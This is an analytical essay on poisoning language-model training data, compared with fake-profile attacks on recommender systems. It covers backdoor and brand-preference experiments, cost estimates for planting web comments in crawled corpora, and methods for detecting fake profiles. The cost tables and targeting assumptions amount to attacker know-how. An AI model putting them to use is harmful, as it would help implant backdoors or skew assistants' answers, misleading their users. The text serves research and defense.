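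For a language model, x is the text of the prompt. The numerator is then proportional to the number of poisoned documents that contain x, and the denominator to the total number that contain it. The poison's weight is therefore its local share, meaning its share of the documents that contain x. If 250 poisoned documents and m clean ones contain x, the weight is 250/(250 + m).

| Clean documents on the matter | Weight of 250 poisoned documents | Poisoned documents needed for a weight of 10% |
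|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 250 | 50% | 28 |
| 2,500 | 9.1% | 280 |
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 1,100 |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 11,000 |

The first row is a backdoor with a trigger that no honest page contains. The calculation doesn't include the size of the rest of the corpus, so the count of 250 can stay the same while the corpus grows. In a recommender, the equivalent of a trigger would be a customer who had rated a combination of products that only the fake profiles had rated. The last row is closer to belief manipulation on a popular topic. There, the attacker needs more poisoned text as the amount of honest text on the topic grows, and a larger crawl usually brings in more honest text.

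The mixture describes a perfect learner, one that reproduces the proportions in its training data exactly. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, differs because honest and poisoned documents adjust the same parameters, so the trained model is not an average of one model trained on each. Poison can therefore have less effect than the mixture predicts. According to the table, a single document would be enough to control a unique trigger, but Souly and colleagues found that 100 were too few. Poison can also have more effect, because real models generalise. It can affect questions that no poisoned document contains, as it did for the brand comparisons that Graf and colleagues held back for testing.

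The mixture therefore leaves out the minimum number of times a model needs to train on the poison to learn from it, even without any competing text.

### What the 250-document experiments held constant

The evidence that the count matters more than the share comes from experiments in which the local share hardly changed. Souly and colleagues' larger training sets diluted the poison more than twentyfold, but if the trigger appeared nowhere in the added text, the poison's local share stayed at 100%. The mixture predicts their result, so their experiments cannot show whether a fixed count would also work against honest text on the same subject.

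The fine-tuning experiments have a similar limitation. In the jailbreak tests, the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples through added harmless instructions. The number of harmful questions with refusals always matched the number of poisoned examples, so poison made up half of the examples about harmful requests in every run. Diluting the poison with unrelated clean data barely mattered. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to their language-switching runs with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it implies that a dataset 100 times larger needs only about a sixth more poison for 80% success. The formula gives 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but the actual runs needed 50 to 90, so only the trend is useful. The researchers also caution that many other formulas would fit about as well.

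They also tested whether a model that has already trained on a lot of clean text is harder to poison. They gave the same poison to three versions of Pythia, taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean pretraining. At the same learning rate, all three learned the backdoor strongly within about four fully poisoned batches. In fine-tuning, however, when all the poison came at the end, the attack needed more of it after 10,000 examples than after 1,000, and the researchers had no good explanation for this.

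The required count also depends on the developer's training settings. One is the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes after each batch of examples. Raising it sixteenfold for GPT-3.5 Turbo cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. An attacker who relies on the figure of 250 therefore assumes that the developer's settings resemble those of the experiment that produced it.

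### Brand preferences and the number of poisoned tokens

Brand preferences are a better test of competition, because the web already contains a lot of text about companies such as Boeing and Airbus. Graf and colleagues used about 40 training tokens per parameter, so a poison rate of 0.001% meant 26,000 poisoned tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest.

The clean text all came from one web collection, so the amount about each brand should have grown in proportion too. At a given poison rate, the local share should have been about the same for every model. If that share decided the outcome, all five models should have shifted by about the same amount. The table lists the published results in order of the number of poisoned tokens, calculated from the poison rate and model size, with shifts in percentage points.

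| Poisoned tokens | Poison rate (tokens) | Model size | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 0.001% | 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 60,000 | 0.001% | 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| 104,000 | 0.001% | 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 260,000 | 0.01% | 65 million | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 284,000 | 0.001% | 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 520,000 | 0.001% | 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 |
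| 600,000 | 0.01% | 150 million | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 1.0 million | 0.01% | 260 million | +15.1 | +2.9 |
| 2.6 million | 0.1% | 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 0.01% | 709 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 5.2 million | 0.01% | 1.3 billion | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 6.0 million | 0.1% | 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 10.4 million | 0.1% | 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 28.4 million | 0.1% | 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
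| 52.0 million | 0.1% | 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the shift rises almost steadily with the number of poisoned tokens and levels off at about 20 points. At the lowest poison rate, it grows from 3.0 to 11.2 as the models get larger, although the simple local-share model predicts no growth. The shift's rank correlation (where 1 means two orderings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated) is 0.97 with the number of poisoned tokens and 0.89 with the poison rate. That difference is small for 15 results, especially since the token count and poison rate are closely related.

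Neighbouring rows with different poison rates are more informative. About 260,000 tokens moved the smallest model by 9.5 points, and 284,000 tokens at a tenth of that poison rate moved the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1. The same two models are also close at 2.6 and 2.8 million tokens. But similar token counts do not always produce such similar shifts. The largest model moved by 11.2 points with 520,000 tokens, while the 150-million-parameter model moved by 16.0 with 600,000.

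These results suggest that the count matters even for well-known brands. But larger models may also learn more from each example, which could have offset a real disadvantage from the lower poison rate in the pairs above. Graf and colleagues used more text for larger models, so their data cannot separate the two effects. It would help to train models of one size on different amounts of clean text with the same brand poison, as Souly and colleagues did for gibberish.

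Repetition is another possible explanation. Each model trained on only 40 different poisoned texts, about 2,000 tokens in total. The smallest dose repeated each text about 13 times, and the 520,000-token dose repeated each about 260 times. Some of the increase may come from the models memorising a few phrasings more thoroughly. The same number of tokens spread over thousands of different reviews might work better or worse.

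It is also unclear which clean documents should count as competition. On a recommender, the attacker's local share is clearly a share of all the film's ratings. For Boeing, the competition could be every page that mentions the company, or only those that compare its planes with Airbus's. If direct comparisons are rare, the poisoned documents may have outnumbered them at every dose, and the experiment would then resemble a backdoor attack more than the brands' fame suggests.

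After fine-tuning, the rank correlation between the number of poisoned tokens and the shift falls to 0.03. The largest model kept a shift of 2.6 points from 52 million poisoned tokens, while the 150-million-parameter model kept 3.1 points from 60,000. Neither the count nor the share of poisoned tokens is a good predictor of how much of the shift these models kept after fine-tuning.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

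Separating count from share requires holding the poison fixed while varying the amount of clean data on the same topic. The closest experiments involve fine-tuning, and in them clean data can strengthen the attack instead of diluting it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poison with little effect on its own can create a strong backdoor when the model also trains on similar clean examples.

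In the main experiment, the researchers told the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers, with no German words in them, for a user called Michael. Earlier research had found that a model fine-tuned on the output of another copy of itself can pick up that copy's habits even from unrelated data, an effect called subliminal learning. A copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists that Qwen had made without the German instruction, for users with other names or none, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

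Longer training does not explain the change, because training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and was zero when the lists were all clean or all poisoned.

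Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so either one could explain the German. A model trained on these lists alone tends to link German to the task, and that link has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation.

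The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. Another experiment used 600 examples that paired the name Michael with bird names that fell out of use after the 19th century. Training on these examples alone made Qwen write like a person of that era in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples that paired other users with modern bird names raised this to 71.9%. The attack still needed enough poisoned examples. With Gemma, 600 poisoned examples gave a rate of 77.3%, but 100 in a dataset of the same total size gave 7.7%.

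Clean data can therefore help a backdoor by giving the model examples without the trigger. Poison that looks harmless when tested alone may become effective in a larger dataset. This result may not carry over to pretraining, where most of the corpus is unrelated to the poisoned task, because unrelated instruction data weakened the effect in the experiments.

None of the language-model experiments described so far directly measures the competition that a push attack faces. In these experiments, the clean examples never mentioned Michael, so they never contradicted the poison about its trigger. Text praising a printer has to compete with honest reviews of the same printer, and the model has no trigger to tell them apart. An experiment could measure this competition by planting the same number of documents praising an invented brand in several corpora and varying the number of honest documents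 about the brand from zero to 100,000. Lam and Riedl's comparison of obscure and popular films comes closer to this than any of the language-model studies.

### Damage to the model as a whole

Some attackers may want to make a model worse at everything, as a rival platform might try to spoil all of a recommender's suggestions. Such an attacker cannot avoid competition by choosing an obscure target. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this general damage by pretraining models on partly corrupted text. They compared each one with a clean model of the same design, trained on the same number of tokens, and recorded the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. The increase Δ approximately followed a power of the poison rate ε:

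Δ ≈ C · ε^a

Doubling the poison rate doubles the damage if the exponent a is 1 and multiplies it by 2.8 if a is 1.5. The measured exponent was not a whole number. It started near 1, then fell during training in smaller models and rose in larger ones. A law fitted to one model therefore doesn't reliably predict the damage to another.

For this goal, the poison rate is the natural measure, and 250 documents in a corpus of billions would do almost nothing. However, the power law does not prove that share matters more than count, because each comparison held the total number of tokens fixed, so doubling the poison rate also doubled the number of poisoned tokens.

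Halder and colleagues also analysed a simplified learner in which each training example concerns exactly one subject. The learner limits the influence of extreme examples, using the best limit for each poison rate. When clean data are scarce, most subjects receive no poison, but those that do have too little clean data to outweigh it, so the poison rate determines how many subjects the learner gets badly wrong. When clean data are plentiful, every subject receives some poison, but the clean examples dilute it.

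In one of the paper's worked settings, the damage grows with the square root of the poison rate when clean data are scarce, and in direct proportion to it when they are plentiful. Removing 99% of the poison would reduce the damage tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. The mathematics is exact only for the simplified learner, and Halder and colleagues present the link to language models as a hypothesis. If it holds, filtering would protect a model's knowledge of obscure subjects less than its knowledge of popular ones.

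## What steering a training corpus would cost

The cost of planting 250 documents in a training corpus depends on how many attempts it takes and how much each one costs. Lam and Riedl divided the cost of a shilling attack into four parts: the attack's size, the difficulty of interacting with the site, the knowledge required, and any other resources. They suggested weighing this cost against the attack's effect to see whether it would be worthwhile.

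Hurley, O'Mahony and Silvestre (2007) found in *Attacking Recommender Systems* that attackers could profit even when they had to pay for every rating they inserted. A restaurant owner can earn recommendations by providing good service, but Lam and Riedl point out in *Privacy, Shilling, and The Value of Information in Recommender Systems* that tricking the system is often cheaper.

### What fake accounts and reviews sell for

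Many sites send a code to a phone number before they open an account, and vendors sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives average prices for the year to July 2025. A verification cost $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo ID. The worldwide average for an Amazon account was $0.12. In attempts to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. At 26 cents per attempt and a 21% success rate, each successful verification costs $1.24 on average.

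At 12 cents each, the accounts for Lam and Riedl's 25 bots would cost $3. A convincing Amazon review costs far more, because the reviewer has to buy the product. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, followed about 1,500 products whose sellers sought fake reviews in private Facebook groups. The sellers refunded the price once a five-star review appeared, and about 15% of them added a commission, which averaged $6.24. Without a commission, a review costs the seller

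P · (1 − λ + τ + f + a)

Here P is the product's price and λ is the seller's gross margin, so P · (1 − λ) is the cost of making it. The other terms are sales tax (τ, 6.56%), PayPal's fee (f, 2.9%) and Amazon's commission (a, 8% in many categories). For a $25 product that costs $15 to make, a fake review costs the seller $19.37. An ordinary sale earns $8, so the seller recovers that cost with 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, it takes 8.1 extra sales. Sellers of shoddy goods with large margins therefore benefit most from fake reviews.

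A fake negative review of a competitor's product is a worse investment than a fake positive review of your own. The attacker pays the competitor full price for the product, and the customers the review drives away may go to any of several other sellers. He et al. therefore expect few such attacks. On the open web, however, a comment attacking a rival's product costs no more than one praising your own.

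The products' average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to a peak of 4.5 stars, then fell back within two to four weeks. Amazon eventually deleted about a third of their reviews, but this took more than 100 days on average, and the seller had already benefited by then. He et al. caution that they could not observe what would have happened without the fake reviews.

Twenty-five reviews at $19.37 each cost $484, while 25 bare accounts cost $3. The difficulty of access can therefore affect the cost of an attack much more than the number of fake users does.

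Social media engagement is cheaper still. Resnick and Sami (2008) described an existing market in paid ratings for the article-sharing site Digg. For NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023*, researchers paid €168 for 1,225 comments, 6,560 likes, 3,739 shares and 15,785 views, and over 93% of these were still online four weeks later. In a similar experiment in late 2025, about €252 bought more than 100,000 units of engagement, according to PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*. Neither total gives a separate price for comments, but the University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which about €10 bought 200 comments, or roughly five cents each.

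Expired domains were the cheapest. At 2023 prices, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled about 41,000 of LAION-400M's images for $60 a year, or 0.15 cents per image. A budget of $1,000 would have bought at least 204,000, at no more than half a cent each. The price per image rises because a sensible buyer starts with the domains that offer the most images per dollar. The price per comment probably rises too, since the pages where anyone can post anything will run out first.

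### A formula for the cost

Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker who wants n documents in the corpus must attempt n/p placements, where p is the inclusion probability. Adding prices gives

cost = c · n/p + F

where c is the price of one placement and F covers fixed costs. In Lam and Riedl's terms, n is the size of the attack, c reflects the difficulty of access, and F includes knowledge and other resources. Their list has nothing like p because a recommender keeps nearly every profile.

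At the 0.13% estimated earlier for a random page, 250 inclusions require about 190,000 pages. If the attacker tries only pages with comments, p is about 4% and 6,300 pages are enough. The campaign is the same either way, because roughly 6,300 of the 190,000 random pages have comments. Software can skip the rest at almost no expense, so the price c applies only to the 6,300.

That number gives 250 inclusions on average, so the attacker could get fewer. For a 95% chance of at least 250, the attacker would need about 7,000 pages, assuming each page passes or fails independently. That assumption fails if a developer strips out all comments, which would remove every inclusion at once.

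None of these market studies gives a price for comments scattered across thousands of ordinary websites. The social media price of five cents is probably too low, because each site has its own sign-up process and moderators. Graf and colleagues posted comments automatically on their own test copy of WordPress with default settings. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments, but only 21% of the WordPress pages in their scan accepted comments without an account. The estimates below therefore use both five cents and $1, an assumed price that allows for accounts and failed posts. At these prices, trying to post on 6,300 pages costs between $320 and $6,300.

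Fixed costs, such as first testing the poison on a small model, could exceed the lower figure. Graf and colleagues' largest model took about nine hours to train on four machines, or 288 processor-hours if each machine had eight processors. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, one test would cost about $900.

### Documents or tokens?

The calculation so far treats a short comment as equal to one of the documents that Souly and colleagues planted. Their 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens. To match that with 50-token comments, an attacker would need to get 8,400 comments into the corpus, which would mean trying to comment on about 212,000 pages. This raises the cost to between $11,000 and $212,000.

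Nobody knows whether to count poisoned documents or poisoned tokens. Each of Souly and colleagues' documents contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, the trigger, and a long stretch of gibberish. If the model learns from the number of times it sees gibberish follow the trigger, 250 short comments might be enough. If it needs a certain amount of gibberish, 8,400 comments would be a better estimate. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of separate training updates matters, which would favour many short texts over a few long ones. An experiment that planted the same number of tokens in documents of different lengths could settle this.

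Gibberish comments may also be harder to place. Graf and colleagues measured the 4% using fluent questions and answers, and a moderator is much more likely to delete random characters.

### Estimates for three goals

The table applies the formula to three goals and leaves out fixed costs. The estimates combine figures from separate papers with the assumptions stated in the table, and are accurate to within a factor of ten at best. For the obscure product, the corpus is assumed to contain 1,000 honest pages about it, each 1,000 tokens long.

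| Goal | What the attacker needs | Included comments | Pages to try | Cost at $0.05–$1 per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare trigger | 250 documents | 250 | 6,300 | $320–$6,300 |
| Rare trigger | 420,000 tokens | 8,400 | 212,000 | $11,000–$212,000 |
| Obscure product | As many documents as the honest pages | 1,000 | 25,000 | $1,300–$25,000 |
| Obscure product | As many tokens as the honest pages | 20,000 | 506,000 | $25,000–$506,000 |
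| Widely discussed claim | 520,000 tokens | 10,400 | 263,000 | $13,000–$263,000 |
| Widely discussed claim | 10% of documents on the subject, with 1 million honest ones | 111,000 | 2.8 million | $140,000–$2.8 million |
| Widely discussed claim | 0.001% of a corpus of 30 trillion tokens | 6 million | 152 million | $7.6 million–$152 million |

The rare-trigger attack is cheap, but so far it has only been shown to produce gibberish in models that had no post-training. A more useful backdoor would cost more. The agent attack that survived post-training in Hu and colleagues' experiments used about 500,000 documents. If each comment counted as one document, the attacker would have to try 12.6 million pages, which would cost $630,000 to $12.6 million. The cost may be even higher because their documents averaged about 200 tokens, four times as long as the comments.

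An obscure product is like a rare trigger because the attacker's text has little honest text to compete with. The two estimates differ twentyfold only because an honest page is assumed to be 20 times as long as a comment. No experiment has tested whether matching the honest text would be enough to change an assistant's recommendations.

For a widely discussed claim, the estimates run from $13,000 to $152 million. Most of that range comes from the dispute over whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned tokens or on their share of the corpus. The first and last of the claim's three rows both rely on results from Graf and colleagues' largest model. In that model, 520,000 poisoned tokens (0.001% of the corpus) shifted brand preferences by 11 points before fine-tuning but only about 2 afterwards. If the number of tokens caused the shift, 520,000 would be enough in a corpus of any size,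 but if the share caused it, a corpus of 30 trillion tokens would need 300 million, nearly 600 times as many.

If the attack needed a large enough share of the corpus, comments could not supply it at any price. At 0.1%, the highest rate Graf and colleagues tested, the attacker would need 600 million included comments and about 15 billion pages to post on. Li and colleagues found 41.4 billion distinct documents in twelve years of Common Crawl. If 3.4% of them had comments, the attacker would have 1.4 billion pages, less than a tenth of the number needed. Posting several comments on each page would help, but it would also be easier to notice.

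Claims in less widely used languages should be cheaper to influence. Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker could saturate the text in such a language more easily because there is less of it. The 4% figure would not apply there, though, because it comes from a pipeline that keeps only English pages.

### Which assumptions matter most

The variable cost is proportional to the price and the number of documents, and inversely proportional to the inclusion probability p, so a tenfold error in any of the three changes the estimate tenfold. An attacker who chose only English pages with comments might raise p to nearly 10%, which would reduce the number of pages needed from 6,300 to about 2,600. If moderators deleted nine out of ten comments before the crawler arrived, the attacker would instead need 63,000 pages.

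Governments and website owners can also change the price. Verifying an account costs about 49 times as much in Japan as in the United Kingdom, although the British figure mostly predates an April 2025 law that banned SIM farms, the banks of phone cards that verification services use. If websites that accept anonymous comments began to require an account tied to a phone number, an attacker would have to pay for a verification on each site. At the advertised American price, this would raise the cost of a comment from 5 cents to 31 cents, or to $1.29 if only 21% of verifications worked.

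### Costs outside the formula

The formula gives the cost of getting text into a corpus, but the attacker gains nothing unless that text changes how the finished assistant behaves. If a campaign succeeds with probability q, the average cost per success is the campaign's cost divided by q. Nobody has measured q for a commercial assistant, but if it were 1%, a $13,000 campaign would cost $1.3 million per success.

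Shillers face less of this risk because they can start small and stop paying if they see no effect. Half of the campaigns that He and colleagues observed lasted six days or less. Someone poisoning a corpus has to pay for everything before seeing any results. If the finished model shows no effect, the attacker can't tell whether the filters removed the comments, post-training erased their influence, or there were too few of them.

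The delay between planting text and the release of a model trained on it would alone rule out many commercial attacks, because many cheap gadgets would be off the market by then. The median product in He and colleagues' sample had been on Amazon for 156 days when its seller began looking for fake reviews. Olmo 3 came out more than two and a half years after the date of the Wikipedia copy in its training data.

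Planted text also leaves evidence. Common Crawl's archive is public, so anyone can search it years later for the same claim repeated across thousands of sites, and the attacker cannot delete those copies. Companies have been punished for deception on a smaller scale. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against a seller of weight-loss supplements over fake Amazon reviews. Almost none of the sellers in He and colleagues' sample were well-known brands, perhaps because famous companies have more to lose. Famous companies would also need to plant the most text, since so much honest text about them already exists.

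Most sellers could spend the money better elsewhere. The lowest estimate for a widely discussed claim, $13,000, would buy about 670 fake reviews of the $25 product, and the median product in He and colleagues' sample had only 45 reviews when its seller started buying them. Someone who wants to change a chatbot's answers can also publish pages for it to find, because many assistants now search the web before they reply. Such a page can take effect within days without entering a training corpus. Souly and colleagues also mention infiltrating the contractors who supply fine-tuning data. Fewer than 100 examples were enough in some of their fine-tuning experiments, but how practical infiltration would be is less well studied.

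Poisoning a corpus makes more sense for people who already post large amounts of text for human readers. A propaganda outlet or a comment spammer has paid for the placements anyway, so any copies that end up in training data cost nothing extra. These campaigns can run for years, so the delay matters less. The state-adjacent propaganda that DFRLab found in Common Crawl fits this pattern, whether or not the publishers had language models in mind.

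## How recommender systems detect fake profiles

An operator who finds fake profiles can leave them out when calculating recommendations, and the attacker then has to create new ones. But some genuine users' profiles look odd too. Williams (2006) points out in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems* that collaborative filtering is good at serving people with unusual tastes, and that this variety of opinion makes it hard to tell those people from attackers.

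A detector can miss fakes or flag genuine users. Recall, also called the detection rate or sensitivity, is the share of fakes that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged profiles that really are fake. Many papers report the false alarm rate instead, which is the share of genuine users that the detector flags. The measures are related as follows:

precision = D · f / (D · f + A)

Here D is recall, A is the false alarm rate and f is the number of fakes per genuine user. If there is one fake for every hundred genuine users, a detector that catches every fake but also flags 3% of genuine users has a precision of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.03), or 25%, so three of every four accounts it flags are genuine.

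### Statistics of a single profile

The simplest detectors calculate a few numbers for each profile and flag extreme values. In 2005, Paul-Alexandru Chirita and colleagues proposed two measures that later detectors still use. The first is rating deviation from mean agreement:

RDMA(u) = (1/N(u)) · Σ |r(u, i) − r̄(i)| / n(i)

N(u) is the number of items that user u has rated, r̄(i) is the average rating of item i, and n(i) is the number of ratings it has. The sum is over the items the user has rated. The result is high for a user whose ratings are far from the average on items that few people have rated, as happens when a fake profile pushes an obscure item. A variant called WDMA divides by the square of n(i), which gives obscure items even more weight.

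Suppose a film has ten genuine ratings averaging 3, and nine fake profiles each give it a 5. Each fake profile also rates 50 other films half a point away from their averages, and each of those films has 100 ratings. The target film then contributes 18% of the sum in a fake profile's RDMA and 54% of the sum in its WDMA. With 94 fake profiles instead of nine, it contributes only 0.7% to either sum, because the fakes have raised the film's average to 4.8 and its number of ratings to 104. These measures can therefore miss a large attack.

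Chirita and colleagues' second measure is the degree of similarity with top neighbours, or DegSim. It averages a profile's similarity to the k profiles most like it:

DegSim(u) = (1/k) · Σ w(u, v)

Fake profiles built the same way tend to be each other's nearest neighbours, and they often resemble each other more closely than genuine users do. Williams measured each profile's similarity to its 450 nearest neighbours, about half of all users. This measure worked poorly on fake profiles about as long as most real ones, so he added a version that uses two neighbours and gives less weight to pairs with few films in common.

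Williams also measured how much each statistic helped to separate fake profiles from genuine ones. Profile length helped most for the random, average and bandwagon attacks. But he averaged over eight profile lengths, and at five of those lengths the fake profiles rated at least 20% of all the films, while the average user in his dataset had rated about 6%. An attacker can avoid this test by making shorter profiles.

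### Classifiers trained on known attacks

General statistics were not enough to distinguish short fake profiles from eccentric genuine ones, so the DePaul group added measures for particular attacks. For the segment attack, one measure compares the average of a profile's top ratings with the average of the rest. Segment profiles contain only 5s and 1s, so the gap is 4 points, the largest possible. Another measure counts how many suspicious profiles appear to share a target.

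Williams combined 15 measures in a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. He split the MovieLens dataset of 943 users in half and added 19 batches of fake profiles, covering different attacks and profile lengths, to the first half. He trained the classifier on that half and tested it on the second half with newly generated fakes.

In push attacks of 1%, the classifier caught at least 70% of the fake profiles for every attack type and profile length tested. It easily detected even short profiles from random and bandwagon attacks, but short profiles from average and segment attacks were harder to detect.

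With no attack, the classifier still flagged about 3% of genuine users. Leaving those users out raised the average prediction error from 0.7742 to 0.7772, which was not statistically significant. Low precision is therefore tolerable if the operator just leaves flagged profiles out, but banning those users would be much harder to justify.

Williams also tested whether detection protected the recommendations. On an undefended user-based system, a 5% push attack raised the target's predicted rating by slightly over 1.4 points with random profiles and by 1.7 with average profiles. Chirita and colleagues' earlier detector at least halved the effect of small average attacks, and the classifier did better except against the very largest attacks. A very small segment attack moved predictions for its chosen audience about as much as a 5% average attack moved them for everyone, and the classifier defended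 against it less well than the earlier detector did. When the segment attack was larger, at 3%, the classifier almost neutralised it.

### Principal component analysis

Classifiers need labelled examples of fakes, which an operator may not have. *Lies and propaganda* (Mehta, Hofmann and Fankhauser, 2007) and *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering* (Mehta, 2007) criticised earlier detectors for needing a lot of training data and still having low precision. Their own methods use no labels and instead look for the statistical properties that make fake profiles effective.

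The best-known method of this kind uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main patterns shared by many variables, in this case users. The detector first rescales every user's ratings to have an average of zero and the same spread, and sets missing ratings to zero. It then calculates how strongly each pair of users' ratings vary together. From these figures it extracts the components, which are lists of weights with one weight per user. The first component describes the most widely shared pattern, the second describes the next, and so on. For each user, the detector squares the weights in the first few components and adds them up. It flags the users with the lowest totals.

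Fake profiles get low totals because the leading components describe the tastes of large groups of genuine users. A fake's filler ratings are random or close to the average, so they have little in common with any real user's tastes. The fakes do correlate with each other, but a few of them cannot produce a leading component.

A simplified case shows when this stops working. If n users all correlate with each other at ρ and with nobody else, the strength of their shared component is 1 + (n − 1) · ρ. For 900 genuine users with a correlation of 0.05, that is 46. Nine fakes with a correlation of 0.8 have a component of strength 7.4, so the first component is the one the genuine users share, and the fakes have zero weight in it. With 90 fakes, the strength is 72, so the fakes' component comes first, and a detector that uses only the first component would flag the genuine users. The order reverses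 at about 57 fakes, or 6% of the number of genuine users. Real tastes form several patterns, so the threshold would be different in practice.

The method also produces only a ranking, with no cutoff between fake and genuine profiles, so the operator has to know or guess how many to remove.

### Testing two explanations of a profile

Another approach treats detection as a choice between two hypotheses, that a genuine user produced the profile or that an attacker did. The survey *Shilling attacks against recommender systems* (Gunes, Kaleli and colleagues, 2014) cites a 2009 paper on statistical attack detection by Neil Hurley and colleagues. The classical test for such a choice is the likelihood ratio:

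Λ(x) = P(x | fake) / P(x | genuine)

The detector flags a profile x if Λ is above a chosen threshold. If both probabilities are correct, no other test with the same false alarm rate catches more fakes.

The choice of films alone can be strong evidence that a profile is fake. Suppose an attacker picks fillers at random and rates 3% of the films on a site with 943 genuine users. A film that five of those users have rated appears in 0.5% of genuine profiles and 3% of fake ones, so finding it in a profile multiplies Λ by 5.7. A film that 500 users have rated is missing from 47% of genuine profiles and 97% of fake ones, so its absence multiplies Λ by 2.1. If each choice is independent, a fake profile is about 1,600 times as likely as a genuine one to include three such obscure films and omit three such popular ones.

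Real users' choices are not independent. Someone who has seen one obscure Hungarian film has probably seen others, so this calculation would wrongly flag film enthusiasts as fake. The test also requires a model of the attack. If an attacker chooses each filler item as often as genuine users do, this evidence disappears and only the ratings can reveal that the profile is fake.

### Coordination around a target

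A thousand suspicious profiles that promote the same item are probably not a coincidence, though a single one could be. In *Shilling Attacks Detection in Recommender Systems Based on Target Item Analysis*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues therefore use RDMA and DegSim to study individual profiles and also look for group characteristics. *Shilling Attack Detection* uses filler ratings to look for a cluster of fake profiles.

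Knowing the target can greatly improve precision. Suppose a first test flags nine fakes and 28 of 943 genuine users, for a precision of 24%. The operator then keeps the flag only on those who gave the suspected target a 5. If only four genuine users gave it a 5, the expected number of wrongly flagged users falls to about 0.1. If 250 did, about seven remain and precision rises only to 55%. Coordinated fake ratings are therefore easiest to detect on obscure items, which were also the easiest to push in Lam and Riedl's user-based experiments.

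Williams also examined items directly with control charts, which factories use to notice when a process goes wrong. The operator groups films with similar numbers of ratings and similar averages, and raises an alarm if a film's average lies too far from the group's. One version places the upper limit at about

X̄ + 3S̄ / √(n − 0.5)

where X̄ is the group's average rating, S̄ is the typical spread of ratings for one film and n is the average number of ratings per film. In one of Williams's groups, films had about 32 ratings averaging 3.5. If the spread is one point, the limit is 4.0. A 1% attack adds nine 5s and raises a typical film only to 3.8, which causes no alarm, while a 3% attack raises it to 4.2. A typical film in the group with about 246 ratings, averaging 3.8, would need some 48 fake 5s to reach its limit. Williams accordingly found low recall for small attacks on well-liked films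 with medium or large numbers of ratings. A genuinely excellent film can also exceed the limit without any attack.

Timing provides more evidence. A profile with a hundred ratings entered in one minute is almost certainly the work of software, and a sudden run of identical ratings may mean that an item is under attack. Williams divided seven months of ratings into three-day intervals, treated the first two months as trustworthy, and looked for later intervals in which a film's average was unusually high or low. He reports good results, but his printed formula seems likely to cause many false alarms because it bases the limit on the number of ratings in the film's history and ignores the number in the new interval. For example, a film with 25 earlier ratings, an average of 3.5 and a spread of one point would have an upper limit of 3.9, so a single honest 4 would exceed the limit in an interval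 with no other ratings.

### Graphs and language models

Later detectors represent coordination as a graph, in which each user is a point and links join users who behave alike. They can then search for unusually close groups, or summarise each user's position in the graph as a list of numbers and cluster the lists. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared two graph-based detectors, GAGE and DGA-MFCA, with the PCA method and CBS, which spreads suspicion from anomalous behaviour to related users and items.

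Their own detector also uses what the items are, which the others ignore. A random selection of clothing might combine baby shoes with a hunting jacket and a wedding veil, while a real customer's purchases usually suggest some kind of person. The first stage, which takes little compute, flags users who are unusually similar to someone else after PCA, and users who choose an unusually large share of unpopular items. In the second stage, a language model classifies each flagged user as genuine or fake based on the titles and descriptions of their items.

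Li and colleagues first used Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters as the auditor. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. The training rewarded correct judgements and clear reasoning, and penalised missing a fake more than accusing a genuine user. They call this version SemanticShield.

They tested all the detectors on film ratings, news reading and clothing purchases, with a stated attack size of 1%. The six attacks were the random attack, the bandwagon attack and four that used machine learning to design the fake profiles. The table gives averages over the six attacks for films and clothing. The precision figures are calculated from the published rates using the formula above.

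| Detector | Films: fakes caught | Films: genuine users flagged | Films: precision | Clothing: fakes caught | Clothing: genuine users flagged | Clothing: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 21.4% | 16.8% | 1% | 26.4% | 31.7% | 1% |
| CBS | 95.0% | 1.6% | 37% | 76.9% | 1.8% | 30% |
| GAGE | 40.3% | 24.9% | 2% | 88.9% | 6.5% | 12% |
| DGA-MFCA | 58.9% | 10.1% | 6% | 65.0% | 7.7% | 8% |
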